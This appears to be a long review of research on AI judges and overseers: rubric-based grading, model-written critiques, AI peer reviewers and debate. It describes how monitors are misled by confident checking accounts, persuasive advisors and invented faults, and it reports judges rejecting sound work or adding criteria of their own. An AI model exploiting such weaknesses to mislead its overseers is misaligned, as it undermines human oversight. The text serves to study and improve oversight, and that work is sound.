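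The judge applied the rubric as written. The model that wrote the criteria made the mistake by accepting the user's premise and turning it into a test. A judge that only checks responses against the rubric would not check whether that premise is true.

The same thing happened when a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumed. The judge therefore preferred an answer that made up a 3 percent rate to one that asked for the rate.

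### Right criteria, wrongly applied

Even with human rubrics, the judges in the table got between 15 and 27 percent of the pairs wrong. Some of these preferences are debatable, but Zhang and colleagues also found clear errors in the judges' reasoning. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that one answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, the user wanted a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge wrote that neither answer met the NFL requirement and picked the one that met more of the remaining criteria. When both answers met every criterion, a judge added its own criterion to break the tie.

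Simple sums make some of these errors more likely, because they allow several minor strengths to make up for one fatal fault. Chen and colleagues similarly point out in their survey that many criteria depend on others, and that a sum that ignores this gives credit for steps that no longer matter, such as making code efficient when it doesn't run.

Strong judges apply narrow criteria consistently. In tests for *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 marked the same answers on 1,306 criteria. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.74 and 0.84 for each pair of judges. When Claude Opus 4.5 marked one set of answers five times, its agreement with itself was 0.98. The judges read the criteria in much the same way, though they could still share mistakes. *SWE Atlas* attributes the agreement to the design of the criteria, each of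 which covers a single point and makes sense on its own.

A weaker judge did far worse. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 493 pairs of answers to medical questions. A second model had written one answer in each pair to meet a given criterion and the other to violate it. The judge marked both answers correctly in 37.7 percent of the pairs, marked both incorrectly in 17.8 percent, and gave both the same mark in the rest.

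### Hints in the wording

Bagaria and colleagues also tested whether a judge's verdict can be predicted from a criterion's wording. They trained a small classifier on the text of criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and the marks given by the judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The classifier never saw the answers or the conversations, but it predicted the judge's marks on new criteria with a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88 percent, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy weights met and unmet criteria equally, so guessing would score 50 percent. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

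Anyone could predict some of the marks from the text of the criteria, even if the wording doesn't sway the judge. A criterion that demands an exact dose is harder to meet than one that demands a polite tone, and a criterion that describes a fault will usually be unmet if most answers don't have that fault.

To rule out such explanations, Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of 1,000 criteria and kept the answers the same. The judge reversed its mark only 16.8 percent of the time for answers from Gemma and 32.2 percent for answers from Llama. In most other cases, it marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet. Bagaria and colleagues count all such cases as failures, but some of these marks may be correct, because an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics".

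The test on paired answers is therefore better evidence that this judge's marks depend too little on the answers it is judging. Neither test shows that the wording caused the marks. Clinicians wrote these criteria, so the problem is not specific to generated rubrics. Stronger judges may be less prone to it. A developer can check for it by giving the judge answers that clearly meet or violate each criterion.

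### How much the quality of a rubric matters

An average effect near zero can mean that a judge ignores its rubrics or that the effects of good and bad rubrics cancel out. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) ran two experiments to distinguish between these explanations. Their judges were two small models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which they had trained to reason before choosing the better of two answers. The answer pairs came from the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer has the more attractive style.

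In the first experiment, each model wrote one rubric per pair. Most rubrics barely shifted the probability that the judge assigned to the correct answer. For Tulu3-8B, harmful shifts clearly outnumbered helpful ones, while for Qwen3-8B the two were about equally common.

In the second experiment, each model wrote five rubrics per pair, and GPT-5 rated their quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then took 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one poor one (1 or 2), and compared the judges' accuracy:

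| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A good rubric raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge by about 14 points, and a poor one lowered it by about 12. If every rubric were either good or poor, Qwen3-8B would need good ones at least 46 percent of the time to benefit overall, and Tulu3-8B at least 57 percent. These figures probably overstate what a developer could gain by picking good rubrics in advance, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

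A better rubric writer can also improve a judge's accuracy. Across four benchmarks, Tulu3-8B's average accuracy fell from 55.0 to 52.8 percent with its own rubrics but rose to 70.4 percent with rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B's rose from 74.7 to 75.6 percent with its own rubrics and to 78.4 percent with the larger model's. The weaker judge gained more from the larger model's rubrics, as with other kinds of advice. But the rubric writer in this system sees both answers, so the larger model's criteria may also reveal which answer it prefers. Kawabata and Sugawara later trained judges to reject misleading rubrics.

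### How a rubric can do worse than guessing

Shen and colleagues found a larger loss with GPT-4o, an older model, on 350 difficult pairs from a benchmark called JudgeBench. They also tested Llama 3.1 405B, and used a second set of pairs, PPE, that records preferences of chatbot users. Each judge wrote its own rubrics:

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
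|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| written from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the task alone lowered the judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, accuracy fell below 50 percent, which random noise in the criteria could not cause by itself. The criteria may have systematically favoured the worse answer, for instance by rewarding detail. Ties are another possible cause, because a rubric that both answers fully satisfy gives no winner.

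Sample answers show the model writing the criteria how answers to the task differ. This experiment used eight, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many JudgeBench questions have one correct solution, so the samples may also have served as reference answers from a stronger model. That could explain why they helped GPT-4o on JudgeBench but not on PPE, although they didn't help Llama on either benchmark.

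The refined rubrics also use sample answers. If more than two of the eight samples meet a criterion, the method splits it into narrower ones. It discards criteria that favour answers from a weak model over those from a strong one, removes duplicates, and gives less weight to criteria whose results tend to match. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.

Shen and colleagues derive these steps from an upper limit on the probability that the total score favours the wrong answer. Suppose m criteria have equal weight. Each favours the better answer by μ on average, with a random error of variance σ², and the errors of any two criteria have correlation r. Their limit then becomes

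exp(−½ × mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)))

The limit falls as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) rises, the same formula that converts correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent votes. Ten criteria whose errors correlate at 0.4 are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Misleading criteria do more harm. If ten criteria are independent but three of them favour the worse answer as strongly as the other seven favour the better one, the rubric is equivalent to only 1.6 good criteria, and deleting the three would raise that to seven.

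### Why studies disagree about self-written rubrics

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, repeated the comparison on RubricBench with other judges and also tried three ordinary benchmarks. Their results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues:

| Source | Pairs | Judge | No rubric | Own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | RubricBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% |
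| Sun and colleagues | RubricBench | GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | 60.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | three ordinary benchmarks | GPT-OSS-120B | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | four benchmarks | Qwen3-8B | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| Shen and colleagues | JudgeBench | GPT-4o | 55.6% | 42.9% |

The choice of pairs explains part of the disagreement. RubricBench contains pairs that mislead judges, so a judge's accuracy without a rubric is already low and a rubric can't reduce it much. DeepSeek-V3.2 started at 38.8 percent, about 11 points below chance. On ordinary benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B is already right 87 percent of the time, and a mediocre checklist can easily make its judgments worse.

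The measured benefit of self-written rubrics also depends on how the judge is tested without one. On the same RubricBench pairs, GPT-4o-mini without a rubric scored 40.2 percent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and 56.1 percent in Sun and colleagues'. With its own rubrics, it scored 46.7 and 51.8 percent. Self-written rubrics therefore seem to help this judge by 6.5 percentage points in one paper and hurt it by 4.3 in the other, mostly because the no-rubric scores differ. Zhang and colleagues' no-rubric judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so part of the benefit in that experiment may come from working through the case in steps, which a rubric forces a judge to do.

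A judge's strength does not simply determine whether writing its own rubric helps. In tests by Sun and colleagues, five judges averaged 57.4 percent on RubricBench without a rubric and 57.3 percent with rubrics they wrote themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 8 points, while Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the five without a rubric, lost 6. A stronger model can write better criteria, but it may already consider them without a written list.

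Methods of writing rubrics don't transfer reliably either. When Sun and colleagues tried Shen and colleagues' refinement method on RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 57.6 percent, slightly less than the 59.0 percent it scored with simple self-written rubrics.

If a rubric can either help or harm, a judge might use one only when it is unsure. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight models and six kinds of checklist, all written by GPT-4o. Each model first judged every case ten times without a checklist. It then used one only if its verdicts had varied by more than a set amount.

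Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist when the models chose the better of two answers, but in none when they scored single answers from 1 to 5. No kind of checklist was best for all models. Human raters disagreed considerably about the single-answer scores, which limits how much any checklist could improve the models' agreement with them.

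### Whether human rubrics are the right standard

In most of these experiments, the correct verdict is the one that people preferred. This may give human rubrics an unfair advantage, because they come from people with similar tastes. In the SQL example, some users would rather have a rough converter than an explanation of why a full one is impossible.

The objection applies most to the recall figures, which count a criterion as missing simply because the annotators listed it. It applies less to the accuracy figures, because Zhang and colleagues' annotators wrote their rubrics without seeing the answers, and the preferences came from separate datasets. Shared taste could still account for some of the 22 to 28 points.

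Human raters may also score inconsistently with the criteria people write. Furuhashi and colleagues examined 102 checklist items that had lowered a small judge's agreement with human scores. More than 85 percent looked usable, and 77 percent of the usable ones overlapped with items that people had written for the same tasks. Either the judge applied sensible items badly, or the human raters had not followed their own criteria.

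*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges without human labels by checking whether a verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places. Having judges write their own rubrics reduced inconsistencies by 16 percent. People were inconsistent on about a third of the difficult pairs. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, since it may apply the same wrong criterion every time.

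Models don't share a single standard that could replace the human one. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five older models wrote and applied their own rubrics in a framework called GER-Eval. The models applied their own criteria fairly consistently but agreed less with one another and with people. They often chose the same criteria as people but interpreted them differently. Their coherence scores were similar to people's for conversations but diverged for summaries.

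The models had the most trouble judging factual work. When they applied human criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.8 to 0.9 on two sets of chatbot answers, about 0.5 on news summaries and less than 0.3 on biomedical summaries. A criterion such as "Is the summary accurate?" doesn't give a judge the knowledge it needs to answer the question.

### Learning criteria from preferences

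Sun and colleagues nearly closed the gap on RubricBench without any human rubrics. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, asks a model what distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one in thousands of past comparisons, which produces a bank of about 1,000 criteria. The method then learns a weight for each criterion and which kinds of task it suits. It repeatedly adds criteria for the pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For a new task, it picks six criteria before the judge sees any answers.

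With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method reached 82.8 percent accuracy on RubricBench, compared with 59.0 percent for self-written rubrics and 83.1 percent for human ones. Four other judges using the same bank scored between 77 and 82 percent. The weights mattered most. When Sun and colleagues kept the method's choice of criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3 percent. Asking what makes a good answer, instead of what separates two answers, lowered accuracy by 9.3 points.

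The learned and human rubrics were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed on 26.8 percent of the pairs, and each was right on about half of these. In one case, a user wanted a short, polite email. The human rubric favoured a longer reply because it was more complete, while the learned rubric favoured the reply that kept to the request. In another, a user asked for a polished version of a text. The learned rubric favoured a neat list of suggestions, and only the human rubric included a check that the answer contained the revised text. At least one of the two rubrics led to the preferred answer on 96 percent of the pairs, so the human rubrics are not the only way to identify it.

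Part of this success may come from learning particular raters' tastes. The training data came from HelpSteer3, which RubricBench also draws on. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test, but that doesn't remove preferences shared by the two datasets.

On the three ordinary benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2 percent as a judge with the learned criteria and 87.0 percent without a rubric. Within that average, the criteria raised accuracy on a test of precise instructions from 67.5 to 81.9 percent, but lowered it on two safety tests, from 91.4 to 82.8 percent and from 83.3 to 72.4 percent.

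## Critiques and explanations written by a model

A rubric lists what any good answer should do, whereas a critique is a claim that one answer has a particular fault. Model-written critiques help overseers find faults they would have missed, but some of those faults are invented or trivial. Explanations can also mislead. In three studies from 2026, some AI judges rejected sound work more often, and caught few additional errors, after reading a long account of how another model had checked its answer or when they had to explain their own verdicts.

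### What a critique adds

A critique shows the overseer where a fault might be, which a bare "reject" does not. Confirming a fault is usually easier than finding one, so even a critic that is often wrong can be useful to an overseer that checks its claims.

Some critiques mislead the overseer with an invented fault, for example by claiming that a function fails on negative numbers when it handles them correctly. Others point out a real but trivial fault, such as an unclear variable name, and the overseer rejects a sound answer because of it.

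False flags do the most damage when most of the work is sound. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are flawed, and that a critic flags 9 of these but also 27 of the 90 sound ones:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| not flagged | 1 | 63 | 64 |

The critic flags 90 percent of the 10 flawed answers and 30 percent of the 90 sound ones, so only 9 of its 36 flags are right. An overseer that rejected every flagged answer and accepted the rest would judge 72 of the 100 answers correctly, while one that accepted everything would judge 90 correctly. The absence of a flag is much better evidence, since 63 of the 64 unflagged answers are sound.

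If half the answers were flawed, the same critic would flag 45 flawed answers and 15 sound ones, so three quarters of its flags would be right. A test of mostly flawed work therefore makes a critic's flags look more reliable than they will be in use.

The overseer does better if it checks the flags. If it confirms all nine real faults and dismisses 24 of the 27 false ones, it judges 96 answers correctly after examining only 36. If it dismisses only 18 of the 27, it judges 90 correctly, the same as if it had accepted every answer unchecked.

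### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test of model-written critiques. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

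CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than the human reviewers, though fewer of both than ChatGPT without the special training.

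Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a program that generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each with a reward model, added a bonus for each passage the critique criticised, and chose the one with the highest total. A larger bonus produced critiques that missed fewer real bugs but reported more false ones. The researchers did not know which bonus size would be best for training.

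Human reviewers also worked in teams with CriticGPT, starting from its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The teams wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own but included fewer invented and trivial faults, so people contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

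Both main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so the results don't measure how often CriticGPT would object to sound code. In an experiment that comes closer to measuring this, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24 percent of these cases, found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

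CriticGPT found faults that the first reviewers had missed. But about three quarters of its objections did not convince the second reviewer that the answer had a serious fault, much as in the example above. Two effects may explain the gap between 24 and 6 percent, and the experiment can't separate them. CriticGPT picked out answers that were more likely to be flawed, and its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers to mark down good answers.

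### When a flag is worth raising

OpenAI's later code reviewer can search a whole codebase and run code. Trębacz and colleagues found that this access helped GPT-5 catch more serious faults and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. They wanted the reviewer to comment only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

value of a flag = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

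Suppose checking a comment takes a programmer 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If a quarter of the comments are right, finding a real fault has to save at least 100 minutes for the comments to be worthwhile. If three quarters are right, 20 minutes are enough. Trębacz and colleagues therefore let the reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. An overseer can apply the same rule to critiques it receives, if it can estimate which ones are right.

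### Reviewers of scientific papers

More recent critics are often right, though their reliability varies with the type of fault. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors, from typos to reversed conclusions, into 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. Twelve AI reviewers then read the altered papers and clean copies. The researchers counted a flag on a clean copy as false only if their checks showed it was clearly wrong.

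This table shows some of the astrophysics results. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models with computer algebra, code and retrieval of cited papers.

| Reviewer | Inserted errors found | Flags on clean copies that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 37% | 1.0% |
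| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 61% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61% | 3.4% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 2.8% |

Claude found more errors with the long prompt, but a larger share of its flags were false. GPT-5.5 found about as many errors with either prompt, and its flags were more reliable with the long one. Skepthical found the most errors with a low share of false flags, which suggests that a critic can be thorough without raising many false flags if it can check its claims.

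The false-flag rates are far lower than the 75 percent in the worked example, partly because "clean" papers still contain real faults. The rates are also calculated per flag, not per paper. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, so an overseer that rejected every paper with a flag might accept almost none.

The share of a reviewer's flags that are false can rise even when the reviewer raises fewer false flags. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9. It also cut the total number of flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9 to 13 percent.

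The share of false flags depended most on the type of error. Across the leading systems, 30 percent of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of the flags about general issues, such as contradictions between the abstract and the results. The gap may partly reflect different checking methods, since Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematics flags with Skepthical's own mathematics module and the general ones with a panel of three language models. Still, an overseer told that an equation is wrong has good reason to rework it before acting.

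### Right place, wrong reason

A critic can also notice a real error and explain it badly. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had three configurations of open models criticise the individual steps of AI agents that were handling customer requests or analysing data. Experienced data scientists then assessed 1,131 of these critiques:

| Judge | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | No error there |
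|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) |
| all | 555 (49%) | 289 (26%) | 287 (25%) |

The cases in the middle column are a problem for an overseer that checks claims carefully. If it finds that the stated reason is wrong, it may dismiss the critique and accept a step that does contain an error. Examining the flagged step as well as the critic's reason can help prevent this.

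Some of the flags in the last column may have been reasonable when the judges raised them, because the judges saw only the earlier steps, whereas the data scientists saw the whole task. The data scientists did not search for errors that all the judges had missed, so the figures measure how reliable the flags were, not what share of all errors the judges found.

With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B located more real errors (362 instead of 266) and raised far fewer false flags (68 instead of 187). It must have become better at telling sound steps from flawed ones, because if it had only become more willing to flag steps, both numbers would have increased.

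### Sensitivity and decision criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, gives these two kinds of change separate measures. It assumes that every piece of work arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer, and that flawed work arouses more on average. The overseer rejects whatever exceeds a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed and for sound work. The decision criterion, c, describes where the threshold lies:

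d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. An overseer with a d′ of 0 can't tell flawed work from sound work at all. At c = 0, it misses flawed work as often as it rejects sound work, and a negative c means it leans towards rejection.

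The critic in the worked example, with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, has a d′ of 1.8 and a c of −0.4. If its developer told it to flag only what it is fairly sure of, and it then flagged 5 percent of sound answers with the same d′, its hit rate would fall to 56 percent. A little over half of its flags would be right, instead of a quarter, but it would miss more than four of the ten flawed answers. Keeping the hit rate at 90 percent with only 5 percent false alarms would require a d′ of 2.9, which no change of threshold can achieve.

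An overseer's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has low sensitivity or a poor criterion. The first problem requires better evidence or a better model, and the second requires a different threshold.

### Long accounts of checking

AI agents often deliver an answer together with an account of how they checked it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 4,551 judgments by five AI overseers and found that a confident account made the overseers less likely to accept bad work.

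The study uses 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that is affordable and has good food and service. The overseer sees four candidates, several review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation is either correct (Le Sel) or breaks exactly one requirement (Chateau West, which is too expensive). The excerpts always include one that reveals the problem, in this case a complaint about an $80 meal.

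The researchers kept the recommendation and evidence the same and varied the assistant's account of its work:

- no account,
- a summary in four steps,
- seven steps that go through the requirements one by one and declare each of them satisfied, or
- the same with an eighth step, which claims to have re-examined one requirement. For wrong recommendations, this is the requirement that the restaurant fails.

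They also varied whether each excerpt carried a label with the name of the restaurant it described. Without these labels, the five overseers together had the following results:

| Account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| four steps | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| seven steps | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
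| eight steps | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers caught nearly every error regardless of what the account claimed, and 98 percent of the time they correctly named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But longer accounts made them reject more correct recommendations. Their sensitivity (d′) changed little, while their criterion shifted towards rejection. The d′ values are imprecise, however, because the formula becomes unstable when the hit rate is close to 100 percent.

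The increase came mostly from the three open models. With the longest account instead of none, false alarm rates rose from 58 to 96 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53 to 75 percent for MiniMax M2.5 and from 37 to 58 percent for Gemma 3 27B. For the two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, they rose from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent, and neither trend was statistically significant. Since both frontier models come from the same company, the experiment can't show whether their increases were smaller because of capability or something else in their training.

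Chen, Zheng and colleagues also classified the reasons the overseers gave for rejecting correct recommendations. Without labels, about 60 percent of these reasons were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. With labels, this reason disappeared, and at the longest account the three open models' false-alarm rates fell by 21 to 32 percentage points. Their false-alarm rates still rose as accounts got longer, from 5 to 30 percent for Gemma and from 25 to 65 percent for Qwen. In about half of the remaining cases, the overseer rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed that it met some requirement.

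It is less clear why a longer account has this effect. Each additional claim gives the overseer another thing to check, and the overseer may count a failed check against the recommendation. The researchers argue that the claims matter more than the length, partly because an account with eight steps did no more harm than one with seven. But those two accounts are almost equally long, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of length.

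The overseers were not always much less confident when they were wrong. Gemma reported an average confidence of 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91 when it correctly accepted one. Qwen's averages were about 94 and 95. A developer could send Gemma's low-confidence rejections to a person, but Qwen's confidence is almost no help in identifying which rejections are wrong.

If half of 1,000 recommendations are flawed, the seven-step account prevents 7 misses and causes 105 more false alarms. It is worth including only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only a tenth are flawed, which is closer to the proportion in much real work, that threshold rises to 135 times, assuming the same error rates.

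The main limit of this experiment is that the evidence against a wrong recommendation was always visible. The results show that a false account does not make these overseers ignore evidence they can see, but the experiment did not test hidden errors. Other results suggest that overseers can be misled. Anthropic's command checker missed more dangerous actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the output of its tools. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in tests where models debated, judges erred mostly by accepting wrong answers.

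### When the judge has to explain itself

Judges also write their own critiques before or after a verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that asking for an explanation makes some code reviewers much more likely to reject programs. On a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 programs when it gave only a verdict and none when it also had to explain itself. But it wrongly rejected 451 correct programs when it had to explain itself, up from 184.

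Part of the problem lay in the test data. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the experiment with six reviewers after auditing the programs. The reviewers rejected 10.6 percent of the supposedly correct programs when giving only a verdict, 14.0 percent when adding an explanation and 16.0 percent when also proposing a fix. They wrongly accepted about 1 percent of faulty programs in each case. The original study had reported average false rejection rates of 41.9 percent with only a verdict and 60.7 percent with an explanation and a fix.

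Even after the audit, many of the rejections counted as false were of programs with real defects. Across 2,082 pairs of verdicts on correct programs, the false-alarm rate was 3.7 percent with only a verdict and 5.9 percent with an explanation and a fix. The effect is therefore real but much smaller in absolute terms than it first appeared. These results also show that a critic's measured false-alarm rate can be too high because the people who labelled the data missed faults that the critic found.

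The order of critique and verdict may also matter. A language model writes from beginning to end, so its critique can influence its verdict only if the critique comes first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, mark answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics. Each judge wrote its critique first, its verdict first, or only a verdict. The researchers then used the marks to train small models and had a stronger model grade the results.

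Putting the verdict first gave the best or joint best result in 12 of 16 comparisons. It also made the judges more lenient. They recognised more of the criteria an answer met but overlooked more of those it failed. This leniency fits the results for code reviewers, who became stricter when they had to explain their judgements.

The advantage was clearest for the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique that then anchors its verdict. They did not test this directly, and their results count against it as a full explanation. If it were, leaving out the critique should also have helped, but this did not consistently improve on putting the critique first. With the weaker judge, leaving it out gave better results in four of eight comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. Many of the differences were small compared with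 the variation between training runs.

The judge wrote these critiques itself. If another model's critique has the same effect, an overseer could avoid that effect by recording a verdict before reading the critique. This would also give it an independent verdict to compare with the advice.

### Revising answers after a critique

Developers often return a critique to the model that wrote the answer and ask for a better version. This can make the answer worse if the critic lacks important information. When Kumar and colleagues had a judge give feedback without seeing the material that the answers had to respect, the revised answers were worse than the originals on both instruction-following and question-answering tasks. The loss in instruction following grew with each round of feedback and persisted even when the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints on the answer.

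*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) gives an example of an invented fault leading to a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly calculated that a house would cost $9,500 more than a buyer's budget, although the prompt contained a false hint of $11,403. A polite critic praised the calculation but asked whether the hint meant that a setup fee was missing. The model then added a fee the problem had never mentioned and changed its answer to $11,403.

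Chang and Geng also tested five older models on questions about cause and effect, where they had other models score the answers. They counted how many wrong answers became right after a critique and subtracted the number of right answers that became wrong. Two different judges scored the same responses:

| Model that revised its answers | Net gain, scored by GPT-4o | Net gain, scored by GPT-5.2 |
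|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

Critiques seemed to help four of the five models when GPT-4o scored the answers, but only one when GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 is the stronger model and its scores may well be more accurate, though agreement with a stronger judge doesn't prove correctness.

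Stern critiques led the models to correct 34 more wrong answers than polite ones did, but also to abandon 49 more right answers. Chang and Geng conclude that a stern tone does harm on such questions. This conclusion is also in doubt because only GPT-4o scored the comparison, and the first experiment shows how much its scores can differ from another judge's.

AI judges also disagree about the quality of critiques. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), they chose the more useful of two critiques of a photograph, one written by a person and one by a model. Claude Opus 5 preferred the model's critique in 51 percent of 600 pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 89 percent. Limiting critiques to between 30 and 60 words lowered this preference by 6 to 19 points, depending on the judge, so part of it was for length. Critiques of photographs can't be checked against a correct answer, but developers can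 plant known errors in code and scientific papers and count how many an overseer catches with and without the critique.

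## Advisors assigned to argue a side

An advisor that argues for one side may help an overseer that is weaker than the model it judges, because the advisor's case can contain facts and reasoning that the overseer would not have found alone. But a strong model can also argue well for a wrong answer.

### Consultancy and debate

Researchers have mostly studied two designs. In consultancy, one model (the consultant) argues for an answer, and the judge may question the model before deciding. In the standard version, researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Both designs also have an open version, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

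An argument from an advisor assigned to a side is weak evidence because the advisor would have argued for the opposite answer if asked. Suppose an advisor produces a convincing case 90 percent of the time for right answers and 80 percent of the time for wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a convincing case multiplies the judge's odds that the answer is right by 90/80, so a judge that started at 50 percent should end at only 53 percent.

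An opponent can restore some of the argument's value as evidence. Suppose an advisor can make a convincing case for 90 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones, and the opponent discredits 10 percent of the convincing cases for right answers and 60 percent of those for wrong ones. A convincing case then survives for 81 percent of right answers and 32 percent of wrong ones, so a judge who began at 50 percent confidence in an answer should rise to 72 percent after seeing its case survive. If the opponent discredited both kinds of case equally often, the judge should rise only to 53 percent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in 2018, argued that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

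Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy with AI judges on nine tasks. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than standard consultancy on all nine. Standard consultancy is easy to beat, however, because a judge that trusts a consultant who is wrong half the time will also be wrong half the time.

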